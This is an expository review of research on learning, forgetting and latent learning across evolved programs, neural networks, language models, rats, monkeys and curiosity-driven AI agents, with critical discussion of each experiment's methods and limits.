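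In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of the time between environmental changes. Populations of up to 22,500 programs alternated between two environments, each of which rewarded a different set of functions and punished the set that the other rewarded. The experiment therefore tested whether programs could regain skills after selection against them. The environment switched roughly every 3, 30 or 300 generations, and the experiment lasted about 30,000 generations.

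At the end of the experiment, Kumawat and colleagues examined more than three million one- and two-mutation versions of the most common program in each population. They counted how many were perfectly suited to the environment that the program was not currently adapted to. The median was about 45,800 when the environment had switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it had switched every 300, and 1 when it had stayed constant. When the environment changed between many random combinations of functions, the median was only 16, so the high counts required the same two environments to keep returning.

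This greatly affected how fast lineages readapted. With a switch every 30 generations, the ancestors of the final program took a median of 3 updates, or about a third of a generation, to adapt fully after each change. With a switch every 300 generations, the median was 19 updates, or about two generations. These figures follow only the lineage that eventually won, so they don't describe how long a typical program took. Three updates is also too short for a long search, so in many cases the winning lineage probably already had the necessary mutation when the environment changed, or acquired it in the next birth.

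The advantage did not extend to new tasks. Kumawat and colleagues moved evolved programs to an environment with 127 tasks that none of their ancestors had been rewarded for. With a fixed mutation rate, programs from all the environments acquired about the same number of tasks. When the mutation rate could also evolve, programs from the environment that switched every 30 generations had higher mutation rates and acquired a median of about 42 new tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. Transferring the evolved mutation rates to the other programs reproduced the differences. Programs therefore acquired new tasks faster because they mutated more, whereas their quick return to old tasks was due to useful variants being only a few mutations away.

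### Networks that keep learning

In the experiments above, a program's abilities changed only between generations. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved neural networks that also learned during their lifetimes. The agents had to learn which foods were safe in summer and which in winter, and the seasons alternated. While an agent learned about winter food, it got no reward for what it knew about summer food.

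In some populations, evolution also favoured networks with fewer connections. These networks became more *modular*, with groups of neurons connected mostly to each other. They learned new food associations faster and kept more of the old ones. Separate modules let an agent change the connections for one season without disturbing those for the other. In Avida, by contrast, sharing parts with EQU had protected OR. But summer returned within an agent's lifetime, so evolution favoured agents that remembered the summer food associations. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can produce networks that protect a temporarily unrewarded skill, but not that a network will protect a skill that never becomes useful again.

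An agent can also lose a skill that would still earn a reward. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk et al., 2024) studied agents that had learned from earlier data and then continued training by reinforcement learning. Such an agent may know how to handle a late part of a game but at first fail to get that far. Until it does, it trains only on the early part, and the updates damage what it knew about the rest, so it has to relearn the late part when it gets there.

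Methods that kept the agents close to their earlier behaviour reduced the problem. In the dungeon game NetHack, they raised the best score for a neural network playing one character from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000. The reward for the later skills had been available throughout, so the problem came from a lack of practice. A robot could lose an incidental skill such as opening doors in the same way, if it trained for long enough in corridors that came before the first door.

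Language models can lose earlier abilities in the same way when developers train them further on a narrow task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that learned a new task by reinforcement learning with models that learned it by imitating given answers. The two methods did about equally well on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence.

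The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, so among the many ways to solve the new task, it tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour. Imitation can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have given. Neither method rewards the old abilities, so a reward for keeping them can't explain the difference. A model that changes little on the new task may still lose a particular old skill, because two models can answer one set of questions alike and differ on another.

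In Avida, an unprotected function decays while it goes unrewarded. In a neural network, a conflict between the new training and the old skill matters more than the missing reward. Kwapong's image classifiers faced such a conflict and collapsed within tens of steps.

How much faster an agent relearns a skill than it first learned it also depends on what it was trained on in between. In the earlier example of a network with two weights, the old skill required *a* = 1, and training on a conflicting task moved *a* from 0.8 to 0.15. With the same step size of 0.1, the network needs 14 steps on the old task to get back to 0.8. A network that starts from zero needs 16, so the earlier training saves only about 12 per cent of the steps. If the new task had used only the other weight, *a* would still be at 0.8 and the network would have nothing to relearn.

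## Experiments that add the reward late

Some experiments add the reward only after the subject has explored a place or an object without it. If the subject then improves much faster than one that hasn't explored, it must have learned something while exploring and kept it until the reward appeared.

Performance before the reward is added can understate what an animal has learned. A rat may know where a maze's dead ends are and still enter them because it gets no reward for reaching the end.

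### Rats that found food late

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett reported an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day. The maze had six choice points, and entering a blind alley counted as an error. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third day, and the last from the seventh. Until then, the rats in the two later groups ate only in their home cages, some time after the run. Their errors fell little while the maze contained no food, then dropped steeply in the days after they first found some. Blodgett called this *latent learning*.

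Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik got a similar result in 1930 with a maze of 14 choice points. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes three groups of rats: one found food after every run, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. The third group soon made as few errors as the group fed after every run, and then fewer. According to Macmillan's textbook caption *Latent learning of a maze*, it had caught up by day 12.

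The timing is the main evidence. The late-fed rats first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so day 12 was the first run it could affect. If rats needed food to learn the maze, these rats should have performed on day 12 like the always-fed rats on their second day. Instead, they performed like rats that had already found food there 11 times.

Tolman concluded that reward affects what an animal does more than what it learns. An experiment by Elliott, which Ormrod also describes, supports this distinction by making the reward worse. Rats that had been running a maze for bran mash found sunflower seeds instead on the tenth day. They slowed down until they were slower than rats that had always received seeds. They had presumably not forgotten the maze, so a drop in performance after a reward gets worse doesn't by itself show that an animal has lost a skill.

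These experiments show less about how long the learning lasts. The rats went through the maze every day, so on day 12 they had last practiced only a day earlier. Jennifer Campanella and Carolyn Rovee-Collier tested a much longer delay with infants, who saw two hand puppets together at three months old. At six months, the infants watched someone perform an action on one puppet and were more likely to imitate it on the other than infants who hadn't seen the two together. They had learned the association without any obvious reward and could still use it three months later. But the experimenters had shown them one of the puppets from time to time, which may have helped them remember.

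### What else might have rewarded the rats

The unfed rats in Tolman and Honzik's experiment also improved somewhat before any food appeared. They may have become less interested in blind alleys they had already explored. They may also have had an unintended reward, since reaching the end of the maze got them out of it and back to their home cages.

A theory in which all learning requires reward can then also explain the sudden improvement. Clark Hull, a leading behaviourist, came to treat the strength of a response as roughly the product of habit, drive and incentive. Suppose leaving the maze has built up a habit of 0.6 for the correct route, drive is 1 and incentive is only 0.2. The response then has a strength of 0.12. If food raises the incentive to 1, the strength jumps to 0.6 overnight, although the habit hasn't changed. On this account, the rats learned the maze before they found food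 because leaving it was a small reward.

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticized them for presenting the experiments as unequivocal proof that animals can learn without reinforcement. He also objected to the claim that behavioural theories couldn't explain the results. The comparison itself is also a problem, because Tolman and Honzik took two of their three groups from one study and the third from another, so the groups may have differed in ways other than when they found food.

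Later experiments dealt with some of these objections by changing how the unrewarded phase ended. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn with five groups of rats. One group explored the maze on five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty place where food would later appear. Another group explored for equally long, but the experimenters removed each rat from wherever it was. Two groups got used to being confined without exploring the maze, and the last group started with food and no earlier exposure.

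The rats whose trials had ended at the future food location later learned fastest. Leaving the maze there may have rewarded them for reaching that spot. But rats removed from arbitrary places also learned faster than rats that had not explored, and their removal could not have taught them a route to any one spot. Getting used to confinement alone did not produce the same benefit.

Sutherland and Linggard's rats had to find a platform hidden under water. In the first phase, one group experienced the platform in the position it would have during the later task, a second group experienced it in a different position, and a third swam in an unrelated basin in another room. The first group learned the task fastest. The second was initially slower than the third, but overtook it after learning the correct position. The early exposure did include a reward, because standing on a platform gets a rat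 out of the water. But the second group had been rewarded in the wrong place, so its later advantage must have come from something else it had learned, probably the layout of the room.

Even without food, exploring may be rewarding to a rat. An experimenter can leave out food and control where the trial ends, but can't remove the rat's curiosity. The experiments are therefore better evidence that rats learn without a relevant external reward than that they learn without any reward.

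Replications have given mixed results. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale reported in 1951 that they had failed to find the Blodgett effect. John Seward had found latent learning in 1949 in a simpler T-shaped maze. He let rats explore for half an hour, without removing them when they reached the end of an arm, and then placed food in one arm. These rats learned to choose that arm much faster than rats that hadn't explored.

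An animal's needs during the first phase may affect what it learns. In 1946 Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a maze with water on one side and food on the other. When the rats were later hungry instead of thirsty, they still went to the water side. But in 1952 Bendig made rats that had already eaten swim through a T-maze containing food. When the rats were later hungry, those that had completed more of these early trials learned the food's location faster. They had been trying to escape from the water, so pursuing one goal does not always prevent an animal from learning about another.

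### Where the food is and how to open the box

The rats could already run and turn before they saw the maze, so they learned where its paths led rather than a new action. A robot that remembers which corridor has a red door has learned something similar, but it still needs to know how to open the door to get through. Studies of children often test the same kind of knowledge. In 1954 Harold Stevenson had children search through objects to find a key, and found that they were later quicker to find other objects they had seen during that search.

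Tolman thought that rats store such knowledge as a *cognitive map*, which would let them find routes they had never taken. In a later experiment by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, rats found their usual path to food blocked and had to choose among 18 others. They most often chose one that pointed towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with this design, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take shortcuts. The only light in the original experiment came from a lamp behind the food, so the rats may have just headed for the lamp. The weak evidence for shortcuts is a problem for the map theory but not for Blodgett's result, since a rat can learn which turns lead to dead ends without being able to work out a shortcut.

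In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle held shut by a pin, a hook and a hasp, which the monkeys had to undo in the right order. The monkeys got no food for opening it, but within two weeks they could do so quickly and with few mistakes. When the experimenters then added food, the monkeys made more mistakes. A late reward can therefore make a subject look less skilled than it is, for example if the sight of food distracts it from the first steps.

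Baldassarre lists puzzle solving among the observations that led psychologists to propose intrinsic motivation. He also cites a 1955 study by Kish in which animals learned a response that only turned on a light. Making a hasp move might reward a monkey in the same way. The monkey would then be learning without food but with a direct reward.

In an experiment reported in 2014, Polizzi di Sorrentino and colleagues separated the effect of a monkey's own actions from the effect of seeing things happen. They gave 16 capuchin monkeys a *mechatronic board*, a type of computer-controlled panel also used in research with young children. When a monkey in the experimental group operated a part of the board in the right way, a box opened and lit up. Each monkey in the control group could operate the same parts, but its boxes opened only when its experimental partner's boxes did. Both monkeys in a pair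 therefore saw the same boxes open, but only the experimental monkey could learn how to open them.

This phase involved no food. When the experimenters later put food in the boxes, the experimental group did better than the control group at getting it. These monkeys had learned what their actions did and used that knowledge once it became valuable. They had also spent more time on the board and handled its parts more, presumably because their actions had an effect. Part of their advantage may have come from this extra practice. The comparison would be cleaner if the control monkeys handled the parts just as often while their partners' actions still opened their boxes.

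### Capuchins that would not test new objects

Capuchins did much worse in *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* (Edwards, Rottman and colleagues, 2014). The machine was a box with a platform, a toy dog and a grape dispenser, operated by a hidden experimenter. If a monkey put the right object on the platform, the dog lit up and squeaked and a grape rolled out. The wrong object had no effect. As long as they could get grapes, the monkeys learned to tell the objects apart, even when both objects in a pair had activated the machine equally often but one had done so only together with another object.

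In the main test, each trial began with the grape dispenser detached. For 30 seconds, the monkey could put either of two new objects on the platform, and the right one would still make the dog light up and squeak. The experimenters then attached the dispenser and let the monkey choose once. By testing an object beforehand, the monkey could have learned which one would produce a grape.

Four monkeys had 15 such trials each. They tested a new object in only 4 of the 60 trials and chose the right object in 3 of those 4. With two familiar objects, they always chose correctly, so they had not lost interest in the grapes or forgotten how the machine worked.

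But the monkeys' training may have caused much of this reluctance. Before the test, they practised with the familiar objects and had to learn not to put them on the platform while the dispenser was off. To move on to the test, a monkey had to leave the objects alone in at least three of five trials. Leaving familiar objects alone made sense, because the monkeys had nothing left to find out about them. But a monkey could easily have learned a broader rule, to do nothing until the dispenser returned, and applied it to the new objects.

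Edwards and colleagues then encouraged the same monkeys to test new objects without food. They did so in 15 of 20 trials, but chose the right object afterwards in only 8 of those 15, about as often as by guessing. When the encouragement stopped, three of the four monkeys stopped testing. The monkeys' failure to use the information from the tests is stronger evidence against latent learning than their failure to test, because reluctance to put objects on the platform could explain only the failure to test.

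Fifteen choices are too few to rule out a small amount of learning. If we treat the choices as independent, monkeys with a true success rate of 75 per cent would get 8 or fewer right in about 6 per cent of experiments, and monkeys with a true rate of 65 per cent would do so in about 25 per cent. Each pair of objects was new, so the monkeys had to learn from very little evidence. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have needed more evidence, or may not have taken in what happened while food was unavailable.

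The two capuchin experiments are compatible. On the mechatronic board, the monkeys had plenty of time to learn lasting effects of their own actions, and food had never been part of the apparatus. In the other experiment, they had to learn a new fact on every trial from a machine they associated with grapes, and the absence of grapes frustrated them. Capuchins can evidently learn a skill before food makes it useful, but they don't reliably collect or use information that would help them later.

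### Objects that a network passed but never had to reach

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue that artificial networks mostly fail to learn information that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful in a future one. They regard this failure of latent learning as an important gap between artificial and natural intelligence.

One test is a maze task modelled on the rat experiments. Each maze is a grid of rooms containing 20 objects, and the agent sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it. During training, it gets instructions to go to 15 of the objects. It gets none for the other five, which differ from maze to maze, although it often passes them. At the end, the agent has to go to those five.

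Lampinen and colleagues trained agents for this task in two ways. Some learned by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes, with images as input, and also had to reconstruct what they saw. Others learned by imitating the best routes in 100 smaller mazes, presented as text characters, and had to predict their observations as well as the correct moves. These extra tasks encouraged both groups to represent the untrained objects rather than ignore them.

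Both kinds of agent did well at reaching the 15 trained objects from new starting points. They did much worse on the other five. They still reached some of these, but an agent can do that just by wandering until it finds the right object.

Other agents got records of relevant past episodes as extra input, both in training and in the final test. They reached the untrained objects significantly more often than the first agents did, though still much less often than the trained ones. The past episodes therefore contained enough information to improve performance, but the first agents had failed to use it.

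The records came from an *oracle*, a selection procedure with built-in knowledge of which episodes were relevant. For the imitation learners, it supplied only episodes from the same maze that included the target object and started at or near the agent's current position. Without an oracle, an agent would have to search its whole memory for episodes that might help. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left this problem out, so their experiment shows what an agent could gain from ideal recall but doesn't test whether it could achieve it.

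Agents with access to the right episode still had to learn how to use it. The reinforcement learners had trained in episodes with five successive goals in the same maze, where it helped to remember what they had seen on the way to earlier goals. When each training episode had only one goal, the retrieved records no longer helped with untrained objects. The records also helped little when the reinforcement learners had trained in 100 mazes instead of 3,072.

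### Why information can be present but unusable

The same problem occurs in language models. A model that has learned the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually say whom Plato taught. If the sentence is in its input, it can also say who taught Aristotle. Without the sentence, it often can't answer that second question, even though it has learned both the fact and how to reverse such a relation.

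Lampinen and colleagues describe a training example as a sequence [x, t, f(x, t)]. In the maze, *x* is the maze and what the agent has seen there, *t* is its current goal, and *f(x, t)* is the best next move. Suppose the goal is a blue pyramid to the left, and a red sphere is visible on the right. Training changes the weights so that the agent moves left from this place when the goal is "blue pyramid". Predicting or reconstructing the view may also store the sphere's position in the weights. But no part of the loss trains the agent to move right when the goal is "red sphere", so the weights can contain the sphere's position without connecting it to the part of the network that chooses a move.

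When the old episode is in the input, the network doesn't need that connection. It can apply a general procedure, such as finding the target in the record and following the path towards it. Training has rewarded this procedure many times with other goals.

Tests with artificial facts and codes showed the same pattern more clearly. In one, a network learned relations among 1,000 invented entities, most in both directions but 200 in only one. It scored close to zero when it had to reverse those 200 without retrieval, and very well when it retrieved the original statements. When no training example contained both directions of a relation, the network reversed only about 12 per cent correctly, even with retrieval. Retrieving irrelevant statements did not help, and neither did training on larger batches without retrieval, so the improvement did not come simply from processing more text.

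Networks can sometimes draw such conclusions without retrieval. In a study by Berglund and others, a model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations between the words may have been enough to produce this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. In their own tests, networks without retrieval did fairly well at reversals when similar entities had similar properties, and worse without these clues.

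Methods other than retrieval might also work. An agent could practise routes to other objects in its imagination while it trains, or a language model could generate the reversed statements and learn from them. Both methods require guessing which tasks will come up later, whereas an agent that keeps its episodes can wait until the task is known.

Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events, has impaired latent learning in some animal experiments, which suggests that animals may draw on memories of particular episodes. In other experiments, rats with such damage still showed latent learning, so remembering episodes may be only one of several ways animals do it.

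### An artificial agent that learns the maze before the reward

Menezes and colleagues used a different type of agent, which does show latent learning without retrieving selected episodes as input. It learns a *successor representation*. For each place and action, the agent estimates how often it will visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The value of an action is then

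value = sum over all places of (expected visits × reward there)

Suppose turning left at a junction leads to the food box in two steps. If the agent turns right, it reaches a dead end, comes back and then turns left, reaching the box in four steps. If each step after the first multiplies the weight of a visit by 0.9, the expected visits to the box are 0.9 after a left turn and 0.9³, or 0.729, after a right turn. While the box is empty, both turns have a value of zero, so the agent has no preference. If the box then yields a reward of 5, the values become 4.5 and about 3.65. The agent can prefer the left turn as soon as it learns where the reward is, because it already knows where each turn leads.

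An ordinary Q-learner, which stores only the values of actions, can't do this. If its values start at zero and it never receives a reward, they stay at zero however long it explores.

Menezes and colleagues tested their agents on an open grid and on a maze with 14 choice points, similar to Tolman's. The agents explored for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. They learned to reach the goal faster and more reliably than agents that had the reward from their first trial. Exploration helped more when it had ended at the future goal than when it was random or had ended elsewhere, much as in the rat experiments. One-way doors restricted where the agents could go, which also helped, especially when the number of steps was limited.

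These agents received exactly zero reward during exploration, so they had no hidden reward for leaving the maze. Their behaviour shows that differences between kinds of exposure can arise without such a reward, though rats may still have had one. The simulation also imitated rats' confinement in the goal box by repeatedly replaying a transition from the goal to itself, which may have added to the benefit of ending each trial there.

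The agents' learning rule trained them to predict which places would follow, so they learned the layout directly rather than as a by-product of another task. They needed this knowledge when the reward appeared. Lampinen's agents, by contrast, had a reason to represent the objects but were not trained to reach five of them.

### Whether animals and networks took the same test

The experiments differ in what subjects did before the new reward or goal appeared and in how much they could learn about it before the test.

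| Subjects | Earlier experience | Experience with the new reward or goal before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolman and Honzik's rats | Running through a maze without food | One meal at the end of the maze | Matched rats that had always found food |
| Spence and Lippitt's rats | Running for water in a maze that also contained food | No runs while hungry | Still went to the water |
| Capuchins of Edwards and colleagues, when encouraged | Testing new objects without food | No grapes from those objects | Chose at about chance level |
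| Agents of Menezes and colleagues | Exploring without reward | Learned over 50 rewarded trials | Learned faster than agents without exposure |
| Agents of Lampinen and colleagues, without retrieval | Learning to reach other objects | No training on the new goals in that maze | Did much worse than on trained goals |

Lampinen's agents faced conditions more like those of Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats than those of Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats. The agents had always been pursuing something else when they passed the objects they would later need, and they had to use what they had learned without further training. Rats sometimes fail under these conditions too. Tolman and Honzik's rats, by contrast, had no food to pursue in the maze at first, and they found food at the end once before the run that revealed their learning.

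The networks also had to store far more. A rat usually learned one maze, whereas Lampinen's agents learned 100 or 3,072. The grid in which Menezes and colleagues tested their agent had only 100 places. These experiments show that learning methods differ, because a successor representation can use unrewarded exploration in a way that a Q-learner can't. They don't establish a general difference between animals and networks, because none of them gave both the same task.

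For a fairer comparison, an experimenter could let a network explore a single maze without any goal, show it a reward once, and then compare its next run with that of a network that had never seen the maze. The experimenter could run the same test on rats, with food as the reward. The experimenter could then repeat the test but give the rats and networks a different goal while they explore, to find out whether pursuing it makes them miss what they will need later. Adding a door that they have to learn to open would test a skill as well as knowledge of the maze.

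## Learning agents trained on curiosity alone

Unlike a rat, an artificial agent can train with no reward except curiosity. The experimenter defines the curiosity reward with a formula and watches how the agent's behaviour changes as that reward rises and falls. Simulated robots and game-playing agents trained this way have learned to lift cubes, walk and dodge enemies. But the curiosity reward for a behaviour tends to disappear once the agent has practised it, so skills often lose their reward without anyone removing it.

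### A reward that fades with practice

Many of these agents earn their reward, as in Curiosity-ES, from the errors of a network that predicts their next observation. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, calculated the reward for each step as

curiosity reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are numbers that another network extracts from the image on the screen. The squared term is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of features. The constant η scales the reward.

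Suppose a robot arm lifts a cube for the first time. For simplicity, let the cube's height be the only feature and let η be 2, so that the reward equals the squared prediction error. The predicted height is 0, but the cube rises to 0.6, so the arm receives a reward of 0.36. If the error halves with each further lift, the next three rewards are 0.09, 0.0225 and about 0.0056. Tipping the cube onto its edge, with a prediction error of 0.1, would give a reward of 0.01, which is far less than the reward for the first lift but more than the reward for the fourth.

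The arm now does better by tipping the cube than by lifting it, although it can still lift as well as before. Whether it keeps this ability depends mainly on whether learning the next behaviour changes the weights used for lifting.

An agent rewarded for failing to predict individual pixels might watch leaves moving in the wind forever, because their motion never becomes predictable. To prevent this, Pathak and colleagues trained the feature network to predict which action the agent had taken between two successive images. This training does little to make the network represent leaves that the agent can't move.

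### An arm and a humanoid over 100,000 episodes

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) recorded how skills appeared and disappeared in two simulated robots. One was an arm with a gripper, working with a red cube and a blue cube in a bin with sloping walls. The other was a humanoid with 20 controllable joints. Each trained for 100,000 episodes with curiosity as its only reward.

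The arm began by pushing both cubes around and soon learned that a cube was easier to pick up after being pushed up a slope. After about 15,000 episodes it settled on the red cube and began its first period of sustained lifting. By about 25,000 episodes it could reliably pick up a cube without using the slopes. Groth and colleagues place its sustained lifting between 20,000 and 35,000 episodes. They suggest that lifting was rewarded indirectly, because the cube's height became a new source of prediction errors and this reinforced the arm's focus on the cube.

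From about 40,000 episodes, the arm took cubes out of the workspace and carried them long distances, but at a lower height. At around 70,000 episodes it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners, and after about 80,000 it began to move both cubes at once.

Each episode ended early if the humanoid was about to fall. The curiosity reward was never negative, so it could collect more reward by staying upright longer, and it spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It then stumbled backwards and forwards, and after about 30,000 episodes it began to swing its arms to take bigger steps. At around 40,000 episodes it stood on one leg with the other stretched out, and it learned to catch itself when it fell backwards, which led it to discover how to sit down. At around 55,000 it went back to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps. After about 70,000 it returned to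 its balancing exercises and added knee bends and stretches.

Unlike the humanoid's other skills, staying upright never became less useful, because falling always cut off further reward. Walking and sitting down brought less reward as they became predictable.

Groth and colleagues measured skill acquisition by saving a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and testing it 20 times. They tested the arm on reaching and lifting, and the humanoid on walking. Each detailed timeline comes from a single run, so another run might produce the same skills at different times or in a different order. However, Groth and colleagues report that varied behaviour emerged consistently.

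### Whether the arm forgot how to lift

Groth and colleagues describe many behaviours as disappearing because the shifting objective overwrote them. Their lifting test can't establish this, because it can't distinguish a lost skill from one the arm has stopped using. The test records what the arm does, and the saved policy has no input that could instruct it to lift. An arm that carries cubes close to the floor gets a low score for lifting, even though it can still grip a cube and raise it a little.

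It is also unclear whether the humanoid that returned to balancing had kept the skill, relearned it quickly or learned it again from the beginning. The reward for balancing may have returned too, since the predictor is itself a network and could have become worse at predicting those movements while the humanoid was doing other things.

An experimenter could use the saved copies to test retention properly. They would take the arm's policies from episodes 30,000 and 90,000, train both with a reward for lifting, and count how many episodes each needs to learn to lift. The comparison would be an arm that had trained on curiosity for 90,000 episodes with cubes too heavy to lift.

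### Frozen snapshots as a store of skills

Groth and colleagues kept copies of the arm's earlier policies rather than trying to stop it from forgetting. They then tested whether these *snapshots* could help with a later task, lifting the red cube for a reward. A hierarchical learning method combined five snapshots, whose weights stayed frozen, with a new, untrained policy, so the learner could use the old behaviours while it trained the new policy.

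Groth and colleagues drew the five snapshots at random from one phase of the curiosity run. The early phase covered the first 10,000 episodes, the middle phase the next 10,000, and the late phase the 10,000 after that. They repeated each condition with five random seeds. For comparison, they trained another learner with hand-designed extra rewards for reaching and moving the red cube.

Snapshots from the middle and late phases sped up learning considerably, and the results were about as good as with the hand-designed rewards. This is evidence that curiosity can produce reusable skills without a person specifying them. It is impressive that this worked with snapshots picked at random from the about 100 in each phase.

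But the "late" phase ended less than a third of the way through the 100,000 episodes, within the period of sustained lifting. Snapshots from episode 70,000 might have helped much less, or they might have helped more if the arm had become better at handling cubes in general. The learner's task was also something that some of the snapshots already did. Stacking the cubes would have been a stricter test of transfer because it is a new task that includes lifting.

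The experiment measured reuse rather than retention, since a frozen policy can't forget. Producing the snapshots also took up to 30,000 episodes of curiosity training, which the learner with hand-designed rewards didn't need. This extra training would matter less if the same snapshots served many later tasks. Groth and colleagues say it is still an open question how an agent could identify which behaviours are worth keeping.

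### A Mario policy on new levels

Pathak and colleagues tested transfer in the video game Super Mario Bros. They trained an agent on Level 1 using curiosity alone. It learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the level. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, although it earned no points for either. They suggest that curiosity rewarded survival indirectly, because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable.

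Pathak and colleagues then ran the Level 1 policy unchanged on Levels 2 and 3. They also trained it further on each level, still with curiosity alone, and compared it with agents that started from scratch on that level. The table shows the average distance covered and the length of training on that level, in millions of iterations.

| Agent | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Level 1, then used unchanged | 31.9 | 319.3 |
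| Trained on Level 1, then on the new level for 1.5 million | 466 | 97.5 |
| Trained from scratch for 1.5 million | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| Trained from scratch for longer | 455.5 (3.5 million) | 42.2 (5 million) |

The unchanged policy did surprisingly well on Level 3, where agents trained from scratch made little progress. On Level 2 it failed almost completely. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the levels' appearance, since Levels 1 and 3 are set in daylight and Level 2 at night. The agent may have been able to run and jump on Level 2 but not to recognize when it should.

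Further training on Level 2 largely solved the problem, but the benefit of the earlier experience is less clear than the averages suggest. The difference between 466 and 399.7 is only about 1.5 standard errors. The agents with Level 1 experience got stuck early more often, passing the 200 mark in 64.2 per cent of cases, against 88.2 per cent for those that started from scratch with the same amount of training on Level 2. But they went much further when they didn't get stuck, and overall they passed the 600 mark in 42.6 per cent of cases, against 14.9 per cent for those that started from scratch.

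The experienced agents trained for 3 million iterations across both levels, and they did about as well on Level 2 as agents that had trained there for 3.5 million. Training on Level 1 was therefore roughly as useful as training on Level 2 itself, which is good evidence of transfer.

On Level 3, by contrast, further training reduced the average distance from 319.3 to 97.5, a drop of about 70 per cent. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent reached a point it couldn't get past. It already knew the level up to that point, so it received almost no curiosity reward, and its policy slowly degenerated.

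Of their results, this one comes closest to measuring retention. It suggests that a fading reward can do more harm than disuse. Unlike plain REINFORCE, A3C, the learning method Pathak and colleagues used, compares the reward with what the agent has learned to predict. If an action used to earn 0.3 and now earns nothing, the reward falls short of the prediction, and A3C makes the action less likely until the prediction has fallen too. Random changes to the policy could then do further damage. Pathak and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the agent had also moved to a different level, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing the reward.

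"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" also tested whether curiosity helps an agent that later receives an outside reward. In VizDoom, a 3-D environment based on the shooting game Doom, an agent explored one map using curiosity alone. It then had to find a vest on another map with different wall textures, starting at least 350 steps away. It learned faster and earned more reward than an agent that trained only on the second map, with both curiosity and the outside reward. This comparison measures transfer, but the first agent also had more training in total.

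### Keys, doors and boxes

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained agents in small grid worlds where they could pick up keys and balls, unlock doors and open boxes. Their method, called C-BET, calculates its reward by counting:

reward = 1 / (times in this state + times the agent has caused this change)

The reward is 0.5 if a state and a change have each occurred once, but 0.01 if the state has occurred once and the change 99 times, so an agent gets a large reward only when both are rare. Opening a locked door is rarer than picking up a key, because the agent has to find the key first. The formula has no term for doors, but it rewards the change that opening one makes, so the agent is rewarded directly for opening a door as long as that change stays rare.

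Because these counts only grow, the reward would eventually fall to almost nothing. Parisi and colleagues point out that if all rewards are zero, every policy is equally good. They therefore reset the counts at random, on average once every 1,000 steps, so that opening a door could become rewarding again. If they reset the counts at the start of every episode instead, the agent would have no record of earlier episodes and would always prefer a path that leads to two places over one that leads to a single dead end.

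The agents trained without any task in three types of grid world. Parisi and colleagues then tested them in ten types, seven of them new, to measure acquisition and transfer before further training. They counted *unique interactions* over 100 episodes, in which an agent picked up, dropped or opened something and caused a change that hadn't occurred before. They also recorded how often an agent reached the goal of a task it hadn't been trained on.

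C-BET agents interacted with the most objects and reached the goal most often, with at least some success in all ten types. An agent rewarded only for reaching rarely visited states did well mostly in familiar worlds. Agents trained on prediction errors did little better than random ones. Because the grid worlds are simple, these agents' predictors learned quickly, and the reward faded before the agents had time to explore.

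Another comparison partly resembles Stanton and Clune's tiles-only control. When Parisi and colleagues removed the change count and kept the random resets, the average success rate fell from 33.6 to 28.4 per cent, so most of the success didn't depend on a separate reward for changing things. With only the change count, the rate was 18.2 per cent. But a state here is what the agent sees in front of it, so an opened door can count as a new state even before the agent goes through it. The success rate covers whole tasks, so it doesn't show how often each agent opened a door.

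Finally, the agents learned the tasks for a reward. Parisi and colleagues froze the exploration policy and added its outputs to those of a new network. C-BET agents that had explored several worlds behaved nearly optimally from the start in most of them. Only C-BET solved the hardest maze that any agent mastered, in which the key is inside a box and balls block the doors. The agents had never found a key in a box during their first phase.

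For agents rewarded for prediction errors, training on curiosity alone first was mostly harmful. On all but the two easiest tasks, they learned better if they started from scratch with curiosity and the task reward together. This result differs from the one in VizDoom, and it shows that training on curiosity first helps only if the curiosity reward lasts long enough to teach something useful. Earlier snapshots might have worked better than the final policies if the agents had briefly learned to handle objects before the curiosity reward faded.

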